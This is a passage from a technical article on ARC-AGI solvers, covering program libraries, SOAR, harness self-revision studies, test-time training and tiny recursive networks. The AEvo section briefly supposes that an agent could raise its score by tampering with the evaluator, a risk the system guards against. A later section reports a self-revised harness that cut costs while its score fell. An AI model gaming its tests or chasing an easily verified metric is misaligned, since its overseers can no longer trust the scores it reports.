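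The way the system draws programs is another reason for doubt. Pang converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives program *i* the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where *s* runs from 0 to 2. A perfect program is then only about seven times as likely to come up as a useless one (*e*² ≈ 7.4). In a library of 538 programs, a single perfect one would come up in fewer than 2% of draws, even if all the others scored zero. Unless the code sharpens these odds in some way, most of the programs the model saw were close to random picks. A run with an empty library would settle how much the stored programs helped.

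### DreamCoder and the choice of what to store

Pang took the idea of a growing library from DreamCoder, a 2020 system that is more selective about what it keeps. DreamCoder alternates between phases that its designers called waking and sleeping. While awake, a neural network proposes programs made of functions from the library. In the first sleep phase, the system looks for pieces that several solutions share and considers adding them to the library as new functions. It chooses the library *D* that minimises

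$$\ell(D) + \sum_i \ell(p_i \mid D)$$

where *ℓ*(*D*) is the length of the library and *ℓ*(*pᵢ* | *D*) is the length of solution *i* when rewritten with the library's functions. Suppose six solutions contain the same 40-symbol routine for stacking cells in a column. Written out each time, it takes up 240 symbols. As a library function that takes three symbols to call, it takes up 58 (40 + 6 × 3). If only one solution used the routine, moving it to the library would lengthen the total from 40 symbols to 43, so DreamCoder would leave it where it was.

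In the second sleep phase, the network trains on tasks it has already solved and on invented ones. The system makes an invented task by running a program from the library on some inputs and recording the outputs.

Pang's library has no equivalent of DreamCoder's first sleep phase. It would store a program for the falling-cells puzzle as a single block, including the special treatment of the colour 5, and the model would have to identify the stacking part as useful elsewhere. DreamCoder's drawback is that people have to write its initial functions by hand, which isn't necessary for a language model that can already write Python. Mikel Bober-Irizar and Soumya Banerjee wrote 77 of these functions for ARC, and their version of DreamCoder solved 4.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks.

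### ArcMemo's memory of concepts

*ArcMemo* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) stores ideas in words instead of code. In the free-form version, each note pairs a situation with a suggestion. These notes tend to be too specific. For example, a note the model wrote after solving task 9af7a82c combined counting, sorting and drawing columns, so it is only useful for another puzzle that needs all three. The structured version splits these into separate entries and lists the inputs and outputs of each. Its entry for sorting objects leaves the sorting rule open, so it can apply to puzzles about size as well as colour.

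To write an entry, the model first turns a solution into pseudocode, because entries made directly from code were full of trivial details. It can also revise existing entries. Before attempting a new puzzle, a reasoning model searches the memory for entries that might apply and tries to work out how to fill in their open parts.

Ho and colleagues tested this on 100 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote Python programs and could retry after seeing its errors. Without memory or retries, it solved 55.17% of the tasks within two attempts. The other results, in percent, were:

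| Memory | No retry | One retry | Two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, with relevant entries selected | 59.33 | 67.33 | 70.83 |
| Structured, with every entry in the prompt | 55.17 | 66.00 | 70.00 |
| Free-form, fixed | 56.67 | 65.67 | 67.67 |
| Free-form, updated during the test | 56.00 | 65.00 | 70.00 |

With the best memory, the model solved about four more tasks out of 100, while the score without memory had a standard deviation of about three. The gain disappeared when the prompt included the whole memory instead of a selection from it. Selection mattered less after retries, and Ho and colleagues also found that memory in general helped less as the model got more tries, since the model could rediscover the ideas. So this kind of memory seems to save work more than it extends what the model can solve.

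Ho and colleagues filled the memory with lessons from 160 solutions that people had written for training tasks, then froze it, so the main result also doesn't show a system learning from its own experience. Only the last row of the table involves learning during the test, with the memory updated after every ten tasks. These updates made no real difference until the second retry, when the system solved about two more tasks, probably because a lesson from the sixtieth task can't help with the tenth until the system retries it.

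Memory also makes mistakes last longer. Ho and colleagues keep lessons only from programs that pass the available test, which for ARC means reproducing the demonstration pairs. As the section on feedback showed, wrong programs often do this too. Without memory, such a program affects only one puzzle, but a lesson drawn from it can mislead the model on many others. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes a way to limit the damage. After each task, the system uses the outcome to revise the notes it relied on, which corrects lessons that were too general or out of date.

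### SOAR: training on the search itself

Stored notes help only if the model finds the right one and applies it correctly. SOAR, the system in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, instead changes the model's weights so that the model itself writes better programs. It alternates between searching for programs and training the model.

During the search, an open-weight model writes 3,000 Python programs for a puzzle and then makes 3,000 revisions, favouring programs that score well or that it has rarely tried to revise. The successful programs and revisions become training examples. Because the search fails on most puzzles, SOAR also relabels failed programs to get more examples.

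The first program for the invented puzzle, which sent every coloured cell to the bottom row, shows how this works. Here is its output on pair C:

```
Input       Correct output    Program's output
2 0 4       0 0 4             0 0 0
0 0 5       0 0 5             0 0 0
0 0 0       2 0 0             2 0 5
```

If we replace the correct outputs in all three pairs with the program's own, we get a different puzzle, in which the lowest cell in each column drops to the bottom and any others vanish. The program solves this new puzzle, so the model can train on the puzzle and program as a pair. DreamCoder's invented tasks also use a program's own outputs as the correct answers.

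The 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 produced 2.4 million relabelled examples, too many to train on, so the researchers compared several ways of choosing up to 50 per task. Their 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.3% of the training tasks from 3,000 samples before any training. Training on correct programs alone, with no relabelling, raised this to 34.7%. Training on randomly chosen relabelled programs raised it to only 32.4%. The best mixture, 25 of the highest-scoring programs and 25 of the lowest, raised it to 36.5%. Relabelling therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement, and only when the examples are well chosen.

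Training the model to revise also helped. The researchers trained it on cases in which a revision had turned a wrong program into a right one. Starting from the untrained model's samples, the search had solved 34.8% of the training tasks, and with the trained reviser it solved 42.9%. A single model trained on both writing and revising did better at each than models trained on only one.

The full procedure repeats the search and the training four times on the training tasks. It then runs two more rounds on the test tasks, without their answers, judging programs by the demonstration pairs. These are the percentages of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks that each model solved:

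| Model | One program | 6,000 samples | 3,000 samples and 3,000 revisions | The same search after SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1.0 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.5 | 12.9 | 25.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8 | 18.5 | 25.6 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 45.5 |

The middle columns are also good evidence on how revising compares with drawing fresh samples. With the same total number of programs, replacing half the fresh samples with revisions added 6 to 12 points.

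SOAR's best-known figure, 52%, is the score the researchers reached by pooling the programs of all five models and taking a vote. Chollet and colleagues write that SOAR improves performance "by up to 52%", which makes the score sound like a gain. Each model gained between 19 and 23 percentage points, a relative improvement ranging from 73% for the largest model to 154% for the smallest.

Most of the gain came from training on other tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.0% after learning from the training tasks, and the two further rounds on the test tasks added about 3 points. This is much stronger evidence of transfer between ARC tasks than either Pang's library or ArcMemo. However, the version that scored 33.0% had trained on programs by all five models, and a version trained only on its own programs scored 19.9%. The pooled programs also came from more rounds of search, but SOAR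 still seems to be partly a way for small models to learn from larger ones.

It also takes a lot of compute, at 6,000 programs per task per round, and each round brings less improvement than the last. As training goes on, the model's programs for the tasks it can solve become more alike. Its programs for unsolved tasks stay more varied, but apparently not enough to keep the improvement going.

### Tuning prompts against a metric

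Text is cheaper to change than weights, and a person can read it afterward. DSPy, a programming framework, treats the prompts in a system as settings for software to tune. The developer lays out the steps, such as "describe the rule" and "write the program", and specifies what goes into and comes out of each. An optimiser then tries different instructions and worked examples for the steps, runs the whole system on a set of development tasks, and keeps whatever scores best on a metric the developer has chosen. If *φ* stands for all the text in the prompts and *m*(*φ*, *t*) for the score on task *t*, the optimiser looks for

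$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi} \frac{1}{|T_{\text{dev}}|} \sum_{t \in T_{\text{dev}}} m(\varphi, t)$$

This has the same form as ordinary network training, with text in place of weights, and it also produces one result for many tasks.

GEPA, an optimiser of this kind, uses more than the score. A language model reads the records of a few runs, including error messages, identifies what went wrong, and rewrites the instruction for one step. If the new version does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on more tasks and may use it as a parent for later versions. It picks parents from the versions that do best on at least one task. Berman's first system similarly protected a program that was the only one to solve a particular example.

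Suppose several programs have failed because they looked for a red line when the test grid had a green one. A score shows only that the prompt did badly. A model that reads the failed programs can add an instruction to check whether a colour is part of the rule, and this may help even on puzzles without lines.

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) note that these methods usually keep the structure a person designed. DSPy can improve the wording of the step that describes the rule, but it won't add a memory to the system. More recent systems let a model edit any part of the harness, including its code.

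*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the search procedure. Its system, AEvo, runs an evolutionary search for a while, then pauses so that a second agent can read the record of what the search has tried. This agent changes how the search selects parents, summarises feedback or uses its budget, rather than writing the next candidate itself, and then restarts the search. An agent with that much control could raise its score by tampering with the test, so AEvo keeps the evaluator out of its reach. Agents can submit candidates but can't see the hidden answers or write scores.

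AEvo scored on average 26% higher, in relative terms, than the best of five other methods, including GEPA, on ARC-AGI-2 and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A relative gain of that size would raise a score of 40% to about 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 edited the search, while Gemini 3 Flash attempted the tasks, so some of the gain may come from knowledge in the editing models that Gemini 3 Flash lacked.

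### Models that revise their own harness

Lehmann and Vahdati removed that complication by having the same model build the harness and play through it. They used ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. Each model started from a nearly empty code repository and wrote a complete harness, which then played five development games. The model received the code, the records of play, the scores and the costs, and could change any part of the harness. After two rounds of revision, there were three versions of the harness, which all also played 20 other games that had no influence on the revisions. The study covered nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three independent runs of each.

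The first harnesses' average scores on the 20 held-out games ranged from 0 to 97 out of 100. After revision, the final versions scored an average of 8.42 points higher than the first on the development games, but only 2.80 points higher on the held-out ones. Lehmann and Vahdati call this 5.62-point difference the harness adaptation gap. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be zero.

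A gap like this is a sign of overfitting, in which changes suit the tasks a system learned from but help less, or do harm, on others. For example, if five games show nothing important in the top row of the screen, a model might write a harness that ignores that row, which would fail on a sixth game that displays a countdown there. The gap is unlikely to be luck, because the study always measured the last version rather than the one that happened to score best. But five games are a small sample. When Lehmann and Vahdati left out one development game at a time, the gap ranged from 3.02 to 7.84 points.

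In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol changed how its harness budgeted actions, managed memory and presented the screen, which raised the held-out score from 29 to 54 at about the same cost. In another run, the same model at a higher effort setting replaced a continuous chain of reasoning with separate calls and a limited memory. This cut the cost from $31.39 to $7.18 per game, but the score fell from 44 to 22. The instructions had asked for high scores at a reasonable cost, and a reduction in cost is much easier to verify than an improvement in play.

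The models were free to leave the harness alone, but none ever did. Each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated what would have happened if the models had gone back to an earlier version whenever it had scored better on the development games:

| Version used on the held-out games | Average score | Runs better / worse than the first version | Cost per game |
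|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.54 | – | $10.30 |
| Last | 27.34 | 15 / 12 | $7.57 |
| Best on the development games | 29.06 | 13 / 5 | $9.15 |
| Best on the held-out games (known only in hindsight) | 30.66 | 18 / 0 | $9.80 |

This simple rule raises the gain from 2.80 to 4.53 points and prevents more than half of the declines. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of it after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test. The improvement suggests that the development scores contained useful information that the models did not use.

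### The run with 39 completed updates

Lehmann and Vahdati also cite a more dramatic failure, in which a system completed 39 of 40 planned updates to its harness while its success on test tasks fell by 14.5 percentage points. The result comes from an experiment by Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*. They used tasks from Terminal-Bench and difficult questions in mathematics and physics, with 80 tasks for learning, 35 for validation and 55 for the test. A method called AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering) had a model edit the harness after every batch of learning tasks, and went through all 80 tasks five times. Zheng and colleagues varied the size of the batch:

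| Tasks per update | Updates completed | Validation tasks solved | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 of 40 | 37.1% → 22.9% | 38.2% → 23.6% |
| 20 | 20 of 20 | 40.0% → 57.1% | 40.0% → 49.1% |
| 40 | 10 of 10 | 37.1% → 40.0% | 41.8% → 43.6% |
| 80 | 5 of 5 | 42.9% → 25.7% | 41.8% → 25.5% |

The first row is the run in question, in which the harness went from solving 21 test tasks to solving 13. It also broke down on the tasks it learned from. An overfitted harness would have kept doing well on those, so overfitting doesn't explain the drop. Just before the last update, all ten tasks in the batch failed before the agent could start on them, because an earlier edit had set a configuration option that the code didn't accept. Zheng and colleagues conclude that frequent edits, each based on little evidence, gave such errors more chances to build up. They ran each batch size only once,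 so the success with batches of 20 may be partly luck.

Even that run nearly failed. After the fourth pass, its harness solved only 6 of the 80 learning tasks, down from 34 at the start, because the edited code was inserting messages in the wrong format. The last pass fixed this, and the final harness solved 43, including 13 that the original had failed, but it failed 4 that the original had solved. In another run, which learned only from the mathematics and physics questions, the same kind of error came at the end, and the final harness scored zero on everything. A version saved two passes earlier had solved 47.3% of the test tasks.

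A third method in the study, TF-GRPO, is a better example of overfitting. It stores written lessons from groups of attempts and leaves the code unchanged. Its success rate rose by 17.1 points on the validation tasks and 3.6 on the test tasks, but fell by 2.5 on questions from computer science and engineering. Zheng and colleagues used validation scores to choose which saved version to report, which somewhat inflates the validation gain.

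A harness can also fit one model too closely. The harness AHE developed with DeepSeek V4 Flash raised GLM-5.1's test score by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. The edits targeted mistakes that DeepSeek's model tended to make, and GPT-5.4 made different ones.

Refinement loops for single puzzles test each new program before preferring it to the old one, and harness revision can include the same step. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that keeps a revised harness separate from the working one until checks show that it improves results on current tasks, still handles earlier ones, and runs properly. The last check is aimed at errors like those that ruined Zheng and colleagues' runs. *Prime Agent* (2026) keeps every version of its notes and saved procedures so that it can restore an old one. Retesting old tasks costs money. At Lehmann and Vahdati's prices, playing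 25 games once with a typical harness would cost around $200.

### Continual Harness: from one level to the next

In the studies above, the system finished a batch of tasks before it revised anything. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that revises its harness during a game and then keeps playing. The agent can edit its prompt, a memory of facts and possible rules, a set of Python routines it calls skills, and a set of helper agents. At regular intervals, and whenever the agent completes a level or loses, a separate call to the model rereads the raw record of play and corrects all four.

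The agent starts each ARC-AGI-3 game with no knowledge from any other, so it can carry what it learns only from one level to the next. This transfer is easier than SOAR's because later levels mostly build on the rules of earlier ones. In its best games, the agent used the first few levels to learn how the game worked, then cleared the later ones almost as efficiently as people do. Saved skills produced 62% of its actions.

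Karten compared it with Hermes, another agent that can save skills, using Gemini 3.1 Pro for both:

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 25 public games | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Total cost | $774 | $5,674 |
| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions per completed level, relative to people | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |

Hermes completed more levels but scored much lower, because ARC-AGI-3 rewards players for using few actions. It could save skills and memories, but only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls did so, while 86% ran code. As a result, it kept rewriting the same kinds of search routines and grid readers.

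The two agents had different stopping rules. Continual Harness stopped playing a game once a level had taken more than five times as many actions as people need, while Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. This explains some of the difference in cost, and it means Continual Harness could never have had a ratio above five. It probably doesn't explain the difference in score. Under the scoring rule Lehmann and Vahdati give, a level that takes more than five times the human number of actions earns nothing, so Continual Harness lost no credit on the level where it stopped, and Hermes could still earn credit on later levels.

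Karten's agent had the same trouble with false lessons as the systems that store notes between puzzles. If the agent saves a guess from the first level as a fact, that guess can spoil every later level. The model itself therefore rates its confidence in each memory entry, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule that play has repeatedly confirmed. Karten says the agent still needs better ways to check its evidence before it saves a rule.

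## Refinement inside a neural network

SOAR trains a model to write better Python, but other systems don't write a program at all. They adjust a network's weights on a puzzle's solved examples until the network turns each input grid into the right output grid, so the weights replace the Python function. This kind of refinement produced the winning entries in both the 2024 and 2025 contests, and some of the networks that use it are thousands of times smaller than a language model.

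### How weights can be a program

A network with weights *θ* takes an input grid *x* and gives a probability for every possible colour in every cell of the output. With different weights it computes a different function, much as a Python program does after an edit. The usual measure of its error on the demonstration pairs is the cross-entropy,

$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{c} \log p_\theta(y_{i,c} \mid x_i)$$

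where *y*ᵢ,c is the correct colour of cell *c* in pair *i*. The error reaches zero only if every correct colour has probability 1. Gradient descent then revises the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)$$

For each weight, the gradient ∇ measures how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly, and *η* sets the step size. The current weights are the candidate, and the error on the demonstration pairs is the feedback signal. This feedback is more specific than a list of wrong cells because its gradient gives a direction of change for every weight. The method works because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, whereas changing one character of a Python program often breaks it.

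However, a network can reach zero error by memorising the pairs. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, trained an ordinary image-processing network from scratch on only each puzzle's demonstration pairs. It solved three of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks (0.75%). A perfect score on the pairs is a fairly good sign that a Python program has captured the rule, but almost no evidence that a network trained this way has. Training therefore needs something besides the error on the pairs to move the weights toward the rule.

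### Test-time training and NVARC

Test-time training starts with a network that has already learned from many other puzzles, so the network needs only a small adjustment for the new one. Chollet and colleagues noted in their report on the 2024 contest that no system whose network wrote the answer grid directly had scored above 11% without test-time training.

The 2025 winner, NVARC, built on the method of the 2024 winner, the ARChitects. In *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025*, Sorokin and Puget list its other components as a large set of synthetic puzzles and an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model. The main network is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its vocabulary cut to 16 tokens, enough for the ten colours and some layout markers. It was trained on 3.26 million examples from about 104,000 puzzles, roughly 90% of them synthetic. NVIDIA, where both developers work, explains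 that long chains of thought would not fit into the contest's time limit. Larger models therefore did the slow reasoning in advance, generating puzzles to train the small one.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* sets out what the released system does with each new puzzle:

1. Make 128 disguised copies of the solved examples, by combining the 8 rotations and reflections of a square with 16 ways of swapping the colours.
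2. Train a small addition to the weights on these copies, going through them once.
3. Show the network each test input in 16 disguises.
4. For each disguise, collect every answer grid to which the network gives a probability above 0.2.
5. Undo the disguises, score each distinct grid, and submit the best two.

The disguises make memorising harder. If we rotate the falling-cells puzzle a quarter turn clockwise and swap the colours 5 and 7, cells slide left and the 7s stay put. A network that had only memorised a 2 in the middle of the bottom row would get most of the copies wrong. To fit all 128 copies, a network has to learn something closer to the rule.

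The addition in step 2 is a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The system leaves each large weight matrix *W* as it is and learns two thin matrices *B* and *A* whose product changes it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here *s* is a fixed scale, and *B* has only 256 columns. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, the system trains about 2 million numbers instead of 16 million. It starts a new adapter for every puzzle, so nothing it learns from one carries over to the next.

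The search in step 4 builds each grid one token at a time and drops it once its probability falls below the threshold of 0.2. The probabilities of all possible grids add up to 1, so at most four can stay above the threshold for each disguise. The median input in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set has 361 cells, and an output of that size needs an average probability of about 99.6% per cell to stay above it.

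NVARC chooses among the candidates by checking whether each one stays probable in new views. Testing them on the demonstration pairs wouldn't help, because the network has just trained on those pairs. A grid's score is the number of times the search found it, minus the average of −log *p* over eight new views. A single bad view can raise this average sharply. A grid with probability 0.3 in all eight views has an average of 1.20, while one with probability 0.9 in seven views and 0.0001 in the eighth has an average of 1.24, which is slightly worse. The idea is that a correct answer should still look right when rotated, while a mistake often depends on the orientation.

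NVARC's winning score of 24.03% cost $0.20 per task. It isn't clear how much of that score came from test-time training. In a small check in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, the released network solved 2 of 18 public test inputs without test-time training and 3 with it. On 30 synthetic puzzles, it solved 2 without and 6 with. The effect can be much larger. *arc tiny transformer models* reports that a 50-million-parameter network solved 9.0% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks with one direct answer each. It solved 47.75% with test-time training, 128 disguised predictions and two attempts, though the extra predictions and the second attempt account for some of the difference.

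More training before the test helps only if the puzzles are suitable. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, the released NVARC network averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set. Further training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised this to 31.72%, and better use of the four graphics processors raised it to 33.06%. The researchers also generated 95,993 synthetic tasks and checked that each task's examples ruled out similar rules. Training on these did no better than training on the real tasks alone. This may be because the synthetic tasks differ from real ones. For instance, every input contains six colours, and no output is larger than its input.

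By November 2026, reasoning models could also run within the contest's limits. With the same hardware and twelve-hour limit, the study's Qwen3.8-27B system scored 44.03% and its Qwen3.8-Flash-Next system scored 56.67%, both well above the improved NVARC.

### Refining the answer while the weights stay fixed

The ARChitects came second in 2025, scoring 16.53% with a system that refines first the weights and then the answer. Their model, LLaDA-8B, is a masked diffusion model, which fills in the hidden cells of a whole grid instead of writing it from beginning to end. For each puzzle, they trained an adapter for 128 steps and then froze the weights. The model started from a fully masked answer grid and predicted a mixture of colours for each cell. The program added the "masked" signal to each cell's prediction and passed the result back to the model, which treated every cell as still open to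 improvement. After many rounds, the program submitted the two grids that had appeared most often.

When the system adjusts its weights, it compares its predictions with known correct outputs. When it revises the test answer, it has no correct grid to compare with, so it relies on what the network has learned about improving a grid. This resembles a language model reviewing its own work without running any tests. On harder puzzles, the ARChitects' model tended to alternate between two or more answers.

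The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced, is built around this second kind of refinement. It keeps a current answer *y* and a latent state *z*, an array of numbers that serves as working memory. One small network *f* updates both:

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z), \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z)$$

The first update uses the question *x* and the second doesn't, so the network can tell the two jobs apart. In outline:

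```
repeat up to 16 times:              # improvement steps
    repeat 3 times:
        repeat 6 times:
            z = f(x, y, z)          # work on the problem
        y = f(y, z)                 # revise the answer
    if training:
        compare y with the correct output and adjust f
```

Each improvement step calls the network 21 times. The network has two layers, so 16 steps pass the data through 672 layers in all. Training adjusts the weights after every step and then continues from the current *y* and *z*, so the network learns to improve unfinished or wrong answers. At test time the weights stay fixed and all 16 steps run.

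TRM, which has 7 million parameters, solved 44.6% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 7.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones, compared with 37.0% and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests on very hard Sudokus, with only 1,000 puzzles to learn from, doubling the network's layers from two to four lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because the larger network memorised more. The larger network used fewer repetitions to keep the depth similar.

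TRM learns a puzzle's rule by refining its weights during training, then applies that rule by refining its answer over 16 steps. It has to learn the rule beforehand because the question *x* contains only one input grid and a learned vector that identifies the puzzle and its disguise, without the demonstration pairs. The network therefore trains on the demonstration pairs of the same puzzles it will be tested on, with the test outputs hidden.

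This also affects the claim that TRM is tiny. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a developer's account of a rival network, the identifying vectors contain more than 100 million further weights. That seems right, since 960 puzzles, 1,000 disguises of each and 512 numbers per vector could give about 490 million. Only one vector is active at a time, so 7 million is a fair measure of the calculation but understates what the system stores.

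A new puzzle requires more training, and the original run took about three days on four H100 processors. McGovern (2025) estimates in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* that the contest allows only about 1/32 of the computing needed for TRM's full training. McGovern therefore trained a TRM on public puzzles in advance and only fine-tuned it during the contest.

### CompressARC and the shortest description

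Liao and Gu's CompressARC starts each puzzle with random weights and learns from that puzzle alone, like the image network that solved only three puzzles. Unlike that network, it looks for the shortest description of the whole puzzle, as MADIL and AlexNot do with symbolic programs.

A neural network can shorten the description of a puzzle. Suppose a sender has to transmit every known grid in the puzzle, including the test input, to a receiver. Written out plainly, each cell takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a puzzle with three demonstration pairs and 10 by 10 grids takes about 2,325 bits. If the sender and receiver have the same network, the sender can instead transmit an input *z* for the network, followed by corrections to the network's predictions.

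The corrections take few bits when the predictions are good. An efficient code needs −log₂ *p* bits for an event of probability *p*. If the network assigns the correct colour a probability of 0.5, correcting that cell takes 1 bit; at 0.99, it takes about 0.01 bits. The total over all the known cells is the cross-entropy again.

The cost of *z* takes more explaining. Suppose sender and receiver share a long numbered list of random draws from the standard normal distribution *N*(0, 1). The sender goes down the list until a draw is suitable and transmits its number. The more particular the sender is, the further down the list the draw will be, and the longer its number. If the sender wants a value that looks as though it came from *N*(*μ*, *σ*²), Liao and Gu show that the chance of accepting a draw is at least roughly *e*^(−KL), where

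$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

The sender therefore needs about *e*^KL draws, and writing down a number of that size takes about KL units of information (one unit, a nat, is 1.44 bits). A value left at *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1 costs nothing, because any draw will do. Fixing a value at 3, give or take 0.1, costs 6.3 nats, or about 9 bits. The total length is

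$$L = \sum_j \mathrm{KL}_j \;-\; \sum_{\text{known cells } c} \ln p_\theta(c)$$

where *j* runs over the numbers in *z*. Gradient descent can reduce this total by adjusting every *μ*, *σ* and weight, so there is no need to search through programs one by one. The unknown test output doesn't appear in the sum. The network can put anything there, and what it puts there is its answer.

There are two reasons to expect that answer to be right. First, a large saving is unlikely to be an accident. For any decoder fixed in advance, at most one in 2^*k* random puzzles has a description *k* bits shorter than the puzzle written out in full, so a saving of 100 bits almost certainly reflects a real pattern. Second, the same network has to produce all the pairs. In the falling-cells puzzle, the shortest description lets cells fall in every pair. To do something different in the test pair, *z* would need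 extra information to single out that pair, which would make the description longer. Neither reason proves that the pattern continues in the way the puzzle's designer intended.

This argument doesn't fully match the actual system, because *L* leaves out the bits needed to store the weights. CompressARC has 76,000 weights and learns a new set for every puzzle. Even at one bit each, they would take up 76,000 bits, while seven full-size grids written out plainly take about 21,000. Liao and Gu's web version, *arc agi without pretraining*, includes a term for the weights in the derivation but then ignores it. In principle, the network could therefore store the puzzle in its weights without increasing *L*.

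The network's design probably prevents this. Liao and Gu built it to treat all colours, all orientations and all the examples in a puzzle alike. If *z* contains no information, the network can't favour red over blue or make the second example differ from the third. Every such distinction has to come from *z*, where encoding it takes bits. NVARC's network learns these symmetries from disguised copies, while CompressARC's has them from the start.

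In one example, task 272f95fa, light blue lines divide a grid into nine boxes, and the solver has to colour some of the boxes according to their position. After 50 training steps, the network copied the lines. After 200 it produced patches of colour that stopped at the lines, and after 350 it had the right colours on the right sides. By the end, 14 of the 18 parts of *z* contained almost no information. The other four held information such as the positions of the lines and a table matching directions to colours, which is close to how a person would describe the puzzle.

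CompressARC solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks using 2,000 steps per puzzle, which took about 20 minutes on an ordinary gaming graphics card. It solved 34.75% of the easier training tasks and, according to Chollet and colleagues, 4% on ARC-AGI-2. It can fill in missing areas, crop, and join dots with lines, but it can't count, rotate a shape or repeat an operation many times. Those limits follow largely from its hand-designed operations, such as moving a grid by one cell. In Chollet's terms, the system has almost no experience but a good deal of prior knowledge, which people built in after studying the training puzzles.

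### What made the Hierarchical Reasoning Model work

TRM is a simplification of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which attracted wide attention in the summer of 2025. HRM has 27 million parameters and two networks, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. Its designers based this arrangement on the brain and reported a score of 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to find out which ones affected its performance.

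The hierarchy contributed little to HRM's performance. When an ordinary transformer (the standard design for language models) of the same size replaced the two networks, it scored within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the difference.

The outer loop feeds the predicted answer back in for another revision. Going from no revisions to one raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. But most of this benefit came from using the loop during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes and run with only one at test time still scored more than 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass. Further passes at test time added much less. The loop seems to help mainly by producing better weights, perhaps because the network trains on many versions of an answer instead of always starting from nothing.

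ARC Prize also trained HRM without the training tasks, using only the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. The score fell from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's performance came from training on the demonstration pairs of the puzzles it was about to solve. ARC Prize concluded that HRM, like CompressARC, is basically test-time training without earlier training, and guessed that the two would score about the same if HRM learned each puzzle separately.

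The foundation didn't have time to run that test, but *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports a similar one. Its network scored 44% when trained on all the puzzles together and 20% when trained on each separately. If HRM behaves the same way, about half of its score comes from a puzzle's own examples, a quarter from the other evaluation puzzles, and a quarter from the training tasks. These proportions are rough because they combine results from two different networks. Still, they suggest that learning from other puzzles matters more than ARC Prize's summary implies when it calls the benefits limited.

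HRM and TRM may not count as refinement loops, because a refinement loop works on each task separately and they fit one set of weights to hundreds of puzzles at once. A person who meets a single new puzzle can't do the equivalent. Chollet and colleagues describe both as networks fitted to a specific task using only that task's examples, which is true of CompressARC but not of HRM or TRM.

### Small networks trained from scratch in 2026

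If the hierarchy isn't needed, the next candidate for removal is TRM's division between *y* and *z*. Jolicoeur-Martineau had tried carrying a single state instead, which lowered Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to do it. Their network, STRM, has one state *s*, in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly:

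$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\,s + a\,f(s + x)$$

The network also rescales *s* before each call. The rate *a* differs for each position in the state. Where *a* is 1, the newest output replaces the old value, and where it is small, the value is an average over many calls. STRM reads its answer only from the slower half.

With averaging, the network scored 91.2% on the hard Sudokus. Without it, the network solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles. Glass and colleagues argue that TRM's separate answer state had the same effect as averaging, because it changes slowly and so makes memorising harder. On their account, the answer state need not be seen as a higher level of reasoning.

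Running more steps at test time raised accuracy on Sudoku from 85.1% with 8 steps to 96.7% with 64. HRM's result on ARC was different, probably because every Sudoku has the same rules. Once the weights contain those rules, the network only has to work through a long deduction, and more steps give it more time to do so. In an ARC puzzle, the harder part is finding the rule, which has to happen during training.

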